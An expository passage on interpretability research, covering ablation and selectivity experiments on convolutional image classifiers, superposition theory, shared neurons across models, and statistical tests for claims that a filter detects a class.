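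Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied to Morcos and colleagues in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by measuring how much removing a filter lowered accuracy on each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a conv-5 filter that responded to beds from the Places version of AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv-5 filters, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

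Picking out the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage somewhat. If removing a filter turned 2% of the network's answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, at random, overall accuracy would not change. But in Places, which has 365 classes with 200 test pictures each, the worst-hit class would lose about 4 points. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with 50 pictures each, the worst-hit class would lose about 9. Chance alone could explain many drops of 10 points on ImageNet, but not the losses for youth hostels and waterfalls.

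Zhou and colleagues controlled for this. They rotated the layer's responses at random, removed one of the new directions, rotated the responses back and again looked for the worst-hit class. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a single filter generally did more damage to its worst-hit class than removing a random direction did.

They agreed with Morcos and colleagues that removing selective units does no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units, and found that it does slightly less. But removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the class it affected most. They also trained a classifier to predict which class this would be from the unit's selectivity for each class. On copies of AlexNet it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Selectivity is therefore a useful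 but unreliable clue to what a unit does for the network.

The two groups also studied different kinds of network. Morcos and colleagues normally used batch normalization in their convolutional networks, and found that it made filters less selective. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, removing single filters did less damage to the worst-hit classes. Dropout, which silenced a random half of the conv-5 filters at each training step, reduced this damage much further. Dropout also lowered accuracy by about 2% and made single filters in conv-4 more important. How the network was trained therefore partly determines how much a class depends on one filter.

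The bed filter matters for recognizing bedrooms, but it isn't a grandmother cell for them. The network's average accuracy is about 50%, so it can probably still recognize many bedrooms after a loss of 15 points, which means the filter is not necessary. It is not sufficient either, because it also helps to identify youth hostels, and its response alone cannot distinguish them from bedrooms.

Zhou and colleagues also removed several filters at once, choosing at each step the filter whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five filters lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random filters had a negligible effect. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they chose the filters using the same pictures they measured the damage on. Even so, removing ten of the 256 filters eliminated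 most of the network's ability to recognize an average class.

### Training a network to be less selective

An ablation experiment shows what happens when a network loses a unit it has learned to work with. It cannot show whether the network could have learned to manage without selective units from the start. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed what the network was trained to minimize:

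loss = classification error − α · S,

where S is the average selectivity of the hidden units, measured much like CCMAS. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective. The table shows what happened when they penalized selectivity.

| Network and data | Average selectivity divided by | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
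| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | +2 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 | −2 points |
| A network like VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 | −0.5 points |
| A network like VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | About −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest reward tested lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and a large one reduced it from about 52% to 25%.

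Training could have avoided the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units, as in the rotated code for cats, dogs, cars and buses. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective combinations. These were also less selective in the penalized networks, so rotation alone doesn't explain the result. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum selectivity of combinations hardly changed. These layers are close to the output, where the classes must be separated.

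The experiment shows that a network can classify pictures well with very little class selectivity in its hidden units, so grandmother cells are not necessary for the task. But a network trained in the usual way may still rely on the selective units it has. Even without a penalty, the units in these networks were far from being grandmother cells. ResNet18's average selectivity was then 0.35, which corresponds to a response about 2.1 times as strong for the favorite class as for the others. At the penalty that gave the best accuracy, selectivity was 0.22, or about 1.6 times as strong. The experiment mostly weakened mild preferences, so we can't infer from it how useful a few near-perfect detectors would be.

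Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks learn selective filters if they can do without them. They trained ten copies of ResNet50 on ImageNet and removed filters from each of its four blocks of layers, either in order of selectivity or at random. Removing the most selective filters did less damage than removing random ones in the first three blocks, but more in the last. Most of the search for grandmother cells has taken place in AlexNet's conv-5, which is also the last convolutional stage of that network.

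Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship in later layers between a filter's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it, but they removed one filter at a time. Ranadive and colleagues removed filters cumulatively, so they would eventually also have removed any spare copies of a filter. Leavitt and Morcos describe an earlier study by Amjad and colleagues in which selectivity seemed unimportant when single units were removed, but beneficial when groups were removed. Redundancy would explain both results.

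Selectivity in the first three blocks rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures) and then fell over the next few. When Ranadive and colleagues strongly penalized selectivity in these blocks from the start of training, the network's final accuracy dropped considerably, but it was almost normal when they waited until after the first epoch. They suggest that selective filters in these blocks provide a crude shortcut early in training and are mostly remnants of that phase by the end. It is still unclear why the network needs this phase, and rewarding selectivity in the early epochs did not help.

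### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give the clearest evidence that a class can depend on a small group of filters, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They used a VGG-16 network trained on Places, with 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they removed one filter at a time and ranked the filters by how much the network's accuracy fell on the training pictures. They then removed groups of filters and tested the network on new pictures, which avoids the inflated figures of the 2018 experiment.

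For single classes, accuracy measures how well the network separated the class from all others, with equal weight on the two sides, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results for ski resorts.

| Filters removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
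| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 filters eliminated 89% of the network's advantage over chance in recognizing ski resorts, and keeping only those 20 preserved 88% of it. As a group, they are nearly necessary and nearly sufficient. The pattern held across the 365 classes. Average accuracy was 53.0% after removing the 20 most important filters for each class, but fell by only 3.6 points when the other 492 were removed instead.

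The four filters most important for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Feucht and Bau (2024) report in *Neuron Interpretation* that removing the snow filter alone lowered accuracy for ski resorts by 9–10%. Snow is good evidence of a ski resort, but the network can often recognize one without the snow filter, and snow also appears in other scenes.

The groups must also overlap. Choosing 20 filters for each of 365 classes takes 7,300 selections from only 512 filters, so each filter belongs to about 14 groups on average. The drop in overall accuracy also suggests that classes share filters. An average loss of 0.7 points across 365 classes is about 256 points in total, and ski resorts could account for at most 100 of them, so more than half of the net loss was in other classes.

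In this layer, each class depends on a few filters out of hundreds, and each filter serves several classes. This is a distributed code in both senses of the textbook definition, though single filters can still have recognizable roles. Bau and colleagues found that the filters that mattered to the most classes matched recognizable concepts best, while those that mattered to only one class or none matched them less well. In a layer of grandmother cells for scenes, the clearest detectors should instead each matter to a single class.

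### Larger groups of selective units

Bau and colleagues chose filters by how much damage removing them caused, while other researchers choose units by what they respond to and then test whether silencing them removes the expected abilities. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) took the second approach in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, using a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. They found units that responded more to faces than to other things, silenced them throughout the network, and measured how often the correct class was among the network's five best guesses.

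The ten worst-hit classes lost 53.2 points on average. When Prince and colleagues instead silenced units selective for scenes, the same ten classes gained 2.4 points. Silencing random groups of units of the same size did not concentrate the losses in particular classes. They chose the ten classes using one set of pictures and measured the damage on another, so the way the classes were chosen does not explain the contrast.

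When face-selective units were silenced, the worst-affected classes included seat belts, cradles and several dog breeds. ImageNet has no class for faces, but dogs have faces, and pictures of seat belts and cradles often contain people. The more strongly a class normally excited a group of units, the more silencing that group impaired its classification, with an average correlation of 0.57 between activity and impairment. This supports using response strength as a guide to function. But the groups were large (in fc-6, over a third of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words), so the experiment provides little evidence about single units.

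*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar test with much smaller groups of filters, in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The test used only pictures that the intact network had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Silencing eight filters selective for a class lowered accuracy on pictures of that class to 61.7%, while silencing eight random filters lowered it to 96.4%. The network still recognized most of these pictures without the eight selective filters. For deer, silencing the selective filters lowered accuracy by only 4.7 points more than silencing random ones.

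Researchers can also switch units on to test whether they are sufficient to produce a response. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model that handles several kinds of input and is not a plain convolutional network. When the researchers drove 15% of its face-selective units toward their "face" response, the model identified nearly any input as a face. A small share of the face units can therefore be enough to produce the answer "face", although the researchers drove a group of units rather than a single one.

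### Filters that others can replace

In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) measured redundancy in three convolutional networks trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. They silenced 2,720 filters one at a time, then replaced each filter's responses with predictions based on eight other filters in the same layer. When silencing a filter did noticeable damage, the replacement helped in 84.3% of cases and typically repaired 68.7% of the damage.

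Much of the information carried by an ablated filter is still present in the rest of its layer, but the later layers aren't set up to use it, which retraining can change. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network could recover to within four percentage points of its original accuracy after losing about 80% of the filters in its most important layers. The damage from an ablation measures how much the network currently depends on a filter, and may greatly overstate how much information only that filter carries.

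Safaai and colleagues also compared two predictors of how much of the damage the other filters could repair. The repair had a correlation of 0.42 with how well those filters predicted the missing filter's responses, but only 0.23 with how closely the missing filter's responses tracked the network's confidence in the correct class. A filter can be highly informative about the task and still be easy to replace, which helps explain why selectivity is an unreliable guide to the damage from removing a single filter.

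A more direct approach is to choose filters by their effect on the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated each filter's contribution to the network's answer. In its simplest form, the contribution is

contribution = h · ∂y/∂h,

where h is the filter's response, y is the score of the chosen class, and ∂y/∂h is how much y changes for a small change in h. A filter with a response of 5 and no effect on the score contributes 0, while one with a response of 1 and an effect of 3 contributes 3. The contribution can also be negative, so a filter that responds strongly to pictures of a class may actually make the network less likely to choose it. (For most of their results, the researchers used a version that averages the effect over several response strengths.)

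The researchers then looked for groups of filters in ResNet50 that tended to contribute together. Removing 2% of a layer's filters, chosen from the groups most closely associated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy for that class and left the others largely unaffected. Across the ImageNet classes, disabling a class took fewer filters when the researchers applied this method to the filters' contributions than when they applied it to the filters' responses.

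## Why would training dedicate a filter to a feature or spread it over many?

A layer with fewer filters than useful features cannot give each feature its own filter. A feature here is any property of a picture that helps the network, such as fur, a wheel or a whole bus. Conv-5 has 256 filters, which is fewer than the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even without counting the parts and textures that help tell the classes apart. So some filters serve several features, or the network ignores some features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same counting argument to explain why neurons respond to more than one thing.

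The argument is sound and rules out 257 dedicated filters in conv-5, but it doesn't rule out 200 dedicated filters with the other 56 sharing the remaining features. It also rules out nothing when there are plenty of filters, as there are for the 20 PASCAL classes.

A polysemantic filter also doesn't prove that the layer had too few filters to give each feature its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes simplified models that had enough units for every feature, yet some units still ended up with several. The random initial weights happened to favor the same unit for two features, and training did not separate them.

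### Three features in two units

Counting shows that a small layer must share or drop features, but not which of the two will happen. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in tiny networks with artificial data, where they knew all the features in advance. Each input is a list x of feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into a few hidden responses h and then tries to restore it:

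h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features the researchers marked as important.

In one experiment, a network had to pass five features through two units. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important and represented them at right angles to each other. When all five were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, the network kept all of them, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Representing more features than a layer has units is called superposition.

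In a smaller example from Shi and colleagues, three features, A, B and C, share two units. Their directions, (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), are 120 degrees apart, and the bias b is zero.

| Active features | Hidden responses | Scores for A, B, C | Scores after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, 0.87 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
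| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the overlap between directions gives B and C false scores of −½, which the ReLU removes. When A and B are both active, the network recovers both at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and no readout could distinguish this input from an empty one. The code therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together.

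### When does sharing pay?

Shi and colleagues compare the error from dedicating a single unit to one of two features with the error from sharing it between them. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. If the unit stores only the first feature, the network makes an error whenever the second is present, so the average error is p. If the unit instead responds with +1 to the first feature and −1 to the second, it fails only when both are present and the responses cancel out. This happens with probability p² and the network then misses two features, so the average error is 2p².

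Sharing a unit between features gives a lower error than dedicating it to one whenever p, the probability that each feature is present in a picture, is below one half. If each feature is present in 1% of pictures, the error is 0.01 with a dedicated unit and 0.0002 with a shared one. Most object classes in ImageNet are at least that rare.

In this example, the best linear readout of the shared unit explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU explains 99% of it when p is 0.01. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that later layers, which contain ReLUs, could recover almost perfectly.

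In larger toy models, the number of features active at once matters more than the total number. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a layer of d units with suitable directions can identify any set of up to roughly √d active features. For 256 units that would be about 16 features, though the theorem mostly describes how the limit grows, not its exact value. If the active features are chosen at random, the limit is much higher and grows almost in proportion to d.

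Elhage and colleagues found that training could drop a feature, let it share dimensions with others, or give it a dimension of its own. The outcome changed abruptly as they varied how rare and how important the feature was. Training also tended to put features that were always active together, as fur, ears and eyes might be, at right angles to one another, and to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together.

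This pattern would fit the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, since few patches of a photograph show both. But the theory is least developed for features related in this way. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out that most work on superposition assumes sparse features that occur independently. In some of their models, related features overlapped, and the overlap helped the network reconstruct them.

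### Why ReLU makes single units special

As with a linear probe, rotating the toy model's hidden responses and its readout together leaves the output unchanged. So far, then, there is no reason to expect a feature to lie along the axis of a single unit.

A ReLU in the hidden layer changes this, because it acts on each unit separately. Suppose feature A produces the responses (1, 0) and feature B produces (0, 1). A ReLU leaves both unchanged. After a rotation by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and a ReLU turns the second into (0, 0.71). The two features were at right angles before the ReLU and now overlap. Elhage and colleagues say a layer has a privileged basis when something like a ReLU treats the unit axes differently from other directions. Conv-5 has such a basis, which may help explain why rotating its responses at random removed most of its detectors.

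A privileged basis makes dedicated units possible but doesn't guarantee them. Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer of a toy model with ten features and five units. When the features were common, units represented single features. As the features became rarer, more units represented several features. At some levels of rarity, a single network had both kinds of unit.

For each level of rarity, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and showed these results only for the one with the lowest error. The task was also artificial, since copying the input doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer. They considered it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

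### What can be proved about the best classifier?

The toy networks only copy their input. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, asked instead what the best possible classifier would learn. They assume that a set of n hidden variables, such as the amount of fur or the number of wheels, determines each picture. The probabilities of the labels depend on weighted sums of these variables. Three numbers then matter:

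- n, the number of variables;
- n′, the number of independent weighted sums that affect the label;
- m, the number of units in the layer.

Zhou and Klindt also assume that the classifier reads its answer linearly from the layer and that training reaches the lowest possible error.

| Conditions | What the best classifier's units contain |
|---|---|
| m is smaller than n′ | In general, a nonlinear distortion of the variables |
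| m is at least n′ | The information relevant to the label, as a linear mixture of the variables |
| m, n and n′ are equal, responses cannot be negative, and strong responses have a cost | One variable per unit |
| m is at least n′, only a few variables are active at once, and different inputs stay distinguishable | Mixtures from which sparse methods can recover every variable |

The second row gives the basic result. It is a reason to expect that linear probes will work, but not that single units will be detectors, because every unit in a typical mixture responds to several variables.

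The third row gives conditions for grandmother cells, and a small example shows why these conditions lead to single-variable units. The example has two independent, nonnegative variables, z₁ and z₂, each exponentially distributed with mean 1. A code's energy is the average of its squared responses, summed over the units. The three codes below have the same total variance.

| First unit | Second unit | Energy | Can a unit go below zero? |
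|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | z₂ | 4 | No |
| 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ | 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ | 5.92 | No |
| 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ | −0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ | 4 | Yes |

Adding two positive variables in one unit takes extra energy, because the square of a sum includes a product of the two. In the third code, which is a rotation, the extra energy terms of the two units cancel, so it uses the same energy as a dedicated code. But the rotation requires a negative response, which a ReLU does not allow. Of the remaining codes, the one that gives each variable its own unit uses the least energy.

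In the fourth row, the layer may have fewer units than there are variables, but not fewer than n′. Zhou and Klindt simulated 16 variables that affected the label only through eight weighted sums, with a layer of eight units. A method given the layer's mixing of the variables recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning, which has to infer the mixing from the responses alone, did less well. Its estimates had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one variable was active at a time, and it did worse with two or three. The theorem shows that the layer retains enough information to identify sparse variables, but a practical algorithm may fail to find them.

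### Does a real layer meet these conditions?

AlexNet meets only some of the conditions for one variable per unit.

| Condition | AlexNet |
|---|---|
| Responses are never negative | Yes, in every hidden layer with a ReLU |
| Strong responses have a cost | Only indirectly, if training penalizes large weights (weight decay) |
| The classifier reads the layer linearly | Only fc-7 |
| Units, variables and relevant weighted sums are equal in number | Impossible in fc-7 |
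| Within a class, the variables are independent and follow exponential distributions | Unknown |
| Training reaches the lowest possible error | Not guaranteed |

The numbers can't be equal in fc-7, which has 4,096 units, because 1,000 classes allow at most 999 relevant weighted sums. (Raising the scores of all classes by the same amount doesn't change their probabilities, so there is one fewer sum than there are classes.) The basic theorem can still apply there, but it leaves the extra dimensions free to vary in any way that doesn't affect the answer. The theorems don't cover conv-5, because two hidden layers lie between it and the output.

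The theorem about single-variable units assumes that the label causes the picture, as when a person thinks of a digit and then writes it. Zhou and Klindt use a different model for pictures that exist first and are then labeled by human observers. This model fits ImageNet's photographs better. The basic theorem about linear mixtures holds for it too, but the only stronger result they prove for it is the one about sparse recovery, which does not give each variable its own unit.

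A network that fails a condition may still develop dedicated units, since the conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. In simulations with five variables and five units, Zhou and Klindt relaxed the conditions one at a time. Allowing negative responses did little harm to the match between single units and single variables as long as the variables stayed positive. But when they flipped the sign of each variable half the time, the match almost disappeared. With the strongest weight decay, all ten networks came close to one variable per unit within a million training steps, compared with only three of ten without weight decay.

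### Holding several things at once

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers and his colleagues proposed a different reason for dedicated units. They argued that short-term memory may have to hold several words or objects at once. If each one activates a pattern over many units, the patterns add up, and the sum can be ambiguous. They call this problem the "superposition catastrophe".

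The dense code for cats, dogs, cars and buses can be ambiguous when two objects appear together. A dog is 01 and a car is 10, so the two together give 11, which is the code for a bus. In the one-hot code, a dog is 0100 and a car is 0010, so together they give 0110, from which both can be identified.

Bowers and colleagues tested the idea in small recurrent networks. According to Gale and colleagues, units that passed the localist selectivity test appeared when the networks had to recall a series of words, but not when they learned words or letters one at a time.

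"Superposition" has two meanings here. Elhage and colleagues use it for permanently storing more features than there are units. Bowers and colleagues use it for momentarily adding the patterns for several things that are present together, which can happen even when there are more units than things. In the dense code, the problem arises only when the layer has to represent two animals or vehicles at the same time.

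But in both accounts, features that rarely occur together can share units safely, while features that often occur together need to be kept apart. In the toy example with three features in two units, the code fails when all three are active, which is a small superposition catastrophe.

An image classifier has less need to keep whole objects apart than a network that must recall a list. ImageNet training uses one label per photograph. A photograph can still show a dog and a car, but a convolutional layer processes them at different positions, so their patterns need not be added together in conv-5. This would fit Gale and colleagues' failure to find any perfectly selective units in AlexNet. Comparing AlexNet with the recurrent networks is not a direct test, because they also differed in size, task and architecture. It would be better to compare versions of the same convolutional network trained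 to report either one object or all objects in a picture.

### Do separately trained networks develop the same units?

If training dedicates units to particular features, networks that start from different random weights should develop some of the same units. If features could lie along any direction in activation space, each network's units would probably mix them differently, and single units would have no close counterparts in other networks.

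In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks on ImageNet, all with almost the same design as AlexNet. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracies were between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each filter in one network, Li and colleagues looked for the filter in the same layer of another network whose responses correlated most with its own.

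| Layer | Filters | Share with a counterpart (correlation above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Conv-1 | 96 | 83% |
| Conv-2 | 256 | 63% |
| Conv-3 | 384 | 37% |
| Conv-4 | 384 | 8% |
| Conv-5 | 256 | 25% |

About 64 of the 256 filters in conv-5 therefore had a counterpart. The standard is fairly lenient, since two filters with a correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter of their variance. But some pairs were nearly identical in every layer shown.

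A filter with no counterpart in another network may still belong to a group that both networks have learned. In an example from Li and colleagues, one network has six filters for faces and another has five, and the two sets could carry the same information even if the filters don't match one to one. To look for such groups, they predicted each filter in one network from a weighted sum of filters in the other, with an L1 penalty that favored using few filters.

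In the first two layers, predictions from an average of 4.7 filters in conv-1 and 2.5 in conv-2 were almost as good as predictions from all the filters. Li and colleagues concluded that these layers mix local codes, in which single units recur, with "slightly distributed" codes, in which small groups of units recur. They would have called the code fully distributed if good predictions had required nearly all the filters.

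In conv-3 to conv-5, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. This could mean that the networks had learned different things, or that the fitting had failed. In conv-5, the error fell from 0.484 to 0.436 when Li and colleagues added a penalty, although the unpenalized model could have used the same weights. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how distributed conv-5 is, beyond the one-to-one matches.

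Matching units show that some axes are not arbitrary, which supports the idea of a privileged basis, but a match isn't evidence of a class detector. The best agreement was in conv-1, where filters respond to simple patterns such as edges and colors. Finding out what a matched unit detects requires a separate test.

### Shared neurons in larger models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) asked how the number of neurons shared between models changes as the models grow. They ran the same inputs through two models and paired neurons that were each other's closest match by correlation, which they call Rosetta neurons. They compared language models with up to 30 billion weights and vision models with up to 5 billion.

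The number of Rosetta neurons R grew with the total number of neurons N according to a power law,

R = cNᵅ, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7,

where c is a constant that depends on the models. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share of the total would fall to between a third and a half of what it was. Untrained models had few matches and no consistent trend, so the matching method alone doesn't explain the growth.

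Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models. For vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron and asked whether the images shared a single feature. As the models grew, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" more often for Rosetta neurons and less often for other neurons. Like other tests based on top images, this one doesn't show what else activates a neuron more weakly.

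One example from a language model is stronger evidence. Dravid and colleagues used a single Rosetta neuron to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages. They ranked the pieces of code by the neuron's response and selected as many from the top as there were pieces of JavaScript in the collection. The selection had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98 out of 1. A random selection scored 0.06, and another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart scored 0.09. The Rosetta neuron is very close to a dedicated detector, but the researchers chose it as a case study, not as a typical neuron.

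To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues extend the idea of limited capacity. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of the r-th feature is proportional to 1/rᵝ, with β greater than 1. In their model, the network's capacity for isolating features in single neurons is proportional to N, and isolating a feature more cleanly brings diminishing returns. Under the best allocation of this capacity, the number of clearly isolated features grows as N^(1/β).

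If β is 2, for example, it takes four times as many neurons to isolate twice as many features. Some of the added capacity goes to features that already had their own neurons, and those neurons become more selective. The less important features remain mixed, and their number grows faster than the number of isolated features. The measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. Since β can be chosen to fit any exponent below 1, the power law alone is weak support for this explanation. The prediction that shared neurons become more selective is a better test, and the measurements agree with it.

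The vision models in this study were transformers, and none was trained as an image classifier. But their neurons resemble convolutional filters in that the same neuron processes every position in the picture and a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The argument about limited capacity could therefore apply to convolutional networks too. If it does, a wider version of AlexNet should have more dedicated filters, but they should make up a smaller share of the total. The exponents may not carry over, because the smallest vision models had about 40,000 neurons, whereas AlexNet has only 1,376 filters in its five convolutional layers.

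Zhou and Klindt provide more direct evidence on convolutional networks by comparing VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. In all 12 pairwise comparisons, counting each direction separately, units that scored higher on an automatic measure of interpretability tended to have closer counterparts in the other model. The same correlation was weak between the neurons of two monkeys (0.16 in one direction and 0.14 in the other) and was not statistically significant in either direction.

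## What would a sound test of a detector filter include?

Suppose a researcher claims that filter 87, in the last convolutional layer of a network like AlexNet, detects buses. A sound test has to rule out luck and distinguish a bus detector from a filter that responds to only one kind of bus or to something that usually appears near buses. The filter and its results below are invented, but the numbers are realistic.

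### Stating the claim first

Saying that a filter "detects buses" can mean at least three things, so the researcher should choose one meaning and set a standard for it before looking at any scores.

| Version of the claim | A possible standard |
|---|---|
| Ranking | AP on new pictures is at least halfway from chance to perfect |
| Threshold | Precision and recall both exceed 0.5 at a threshold fixed in advance |
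| Causal role | Silencing filter 87 harms the recognition of buses more than silencing any other filter |

These cutoffs are arbitrary, but a researcher who fixes them in advance cannot adjust them to fit the result. The standard for a grandmother cell would be the localist test that Gale and colleagues applied, in which every image of a bus must activate the filter more strongly than any image of something else.

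The claim must also be falsifiable. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) criticizes the prediction that we should find selective neurons if selectivity matters to a network, because such neurons might exist even if it didn't. A stronger prediction is that silencing a neuron will lower accuracy on pictures that contain its feature, in proportion to how selective the neuron is.

### Choosing the pictures

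The researcher has 24,000 boxed objects from 20 classes, and 480 of them (2%) are buses. The researcher has to report this prevalence because precision depends on it. Annotators also record whether each bus faces the camera or stands side-on.

The researcher then divides the photographs at random into a selection half and a test half, each with 12,000 objects and 240 buses. The researcher divides photographs rather than boxes because two buses parked side by side may be the same model in the same light. If one went into each half, the test half could contain a bus nearly identical to one in the selection half.

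### Why the winning filter's score is too high

Filter 87 has the highest AP for buses of all 256 filters on the selection half, 0.62. That score is probably too high, because choosing the best filter favors filters that scored well on these pictures by chance. Suppose ten filters all have a true AP of 0.55, and the measured AP is typically off by 0.03. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.55 + 1.54 × 0.03 = 0.60 on average. On new pictures, that filter would average 0.55.

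The remedy is to choose the filter on one half of the pictures and score it on the other. For filter 87, the number to report is its AP of 0.58 on the test half. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers not evaluate a unit's description on the pictures they used to write it.

Ignoring this rule can produce high test accuracy even when the data contain no signal. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* describes a simulation with 160 samples in two classes and 20,000 features of random noise. When the researchers used all the samples to choose features, a linear SVM reached a test accuracy of 91%. When they chose features using only the training samples, accuracy was between 45% and 56%, as expected from guessing.

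### The best of 5,120 scores

Agrawal and colleagues computed 5,120 scores. In a small collection of images, the best of that many scores would be well above chance even if no filter were related to any class.

If a filter randomly ranks a test set of 200 objects, ten from each of 20 classes, the chance that its top two objects belong to the same class is 9/199, or 4.5%. We would expect this for about 12 of 256 such filters. Each would have an AP of at least 0.2 for that class, four times the prevalence, by chance. The problem is much smaller with 240 buses, because two buses at the top of the list contribute only 2/240, or 0.008, to the AP.

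A permutation test shows how high the best score among the bus filters could get by luck. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes the method for brain scans, where researchers test thousands of points at once.

1. Compute the AP for buses of all 256 filters on the selection half and note the highest, 0.62.
2. Shuffle the class labels among the objects, leaving the filter responses unchanged.
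3. Compute all 256 scores again with the shuffled labels, and keep only the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 9,999 shuffled maxima.
5. Count how many of these maxima are at least 0.62. If the count is b, the p-value is (b + 1)/(9,999 + 1).

The maximum is the right number to keep because a search produces at least one false positive exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains. Adding one to both counts includes the real data among the possible arrangements, so the p-value cannot be zero. *Microscale organization and separability of upper extremity representations* used the same procedure on recordings from the human motor cortex, with 5,000 shuffles and the maximum over all electrodes.

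In the example, 95% of the shuffled maxima are below about 0.031 and none comes near 0.62, so the p-value is 0.0001. The Bonferroni correction is a simpler alternative that multiplies each filter's own p-value by 256. *PERMUTOOLS* describes it as overly conservative. For example, if a filter has ten copies, Bonferroni corrects for ten separate chances of a lucky score, while shuffling corrects for only one because all ten copies get the same score in every shuffle.

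Buses often appear together, so the researcher should keep each photograph's labels together and swap them only between photographs with the same number of boxes. Otherwise the shuffled data would be less clumped than the real data, and the test would underestimate the role of luck. For a search over all 20 classes, the researcher can convert each AP to a p-value for its own class and keep the smallest p-value from each shuffle, an option that *Permutation inference for the general linear model* also describes. Keeping the highest AP would not work, because people are so common in PASCAL VOC that the highest shuffled AP would practically always be for "person".

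A small p-value rules out only luck, so a filter with an AP of 0.05 would also pass this test, even though it would be nearly useless for finding buses. The test is most useful when there are too few examples to divide into halves. If the researcher chose filter 87 using other pictures, its score on the test half is a single comparison and needs no correction.

Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) looked for single-concept neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They compared every neuron with every category of medical diagnosis and applied a Bonferroni correction. In one of four prediction tasks, the neuron they selected was more closely associated with transport accidents than any of the roughly 2,300 others, yet its corrected p-value was 1.00. Some neuron has to rank first for every concept, so ranking first is not evidence of a detector.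 The selected neurons passed the corrected significance test in two of the four tasks, but none was selective enough for them to call it a grandmother cell.

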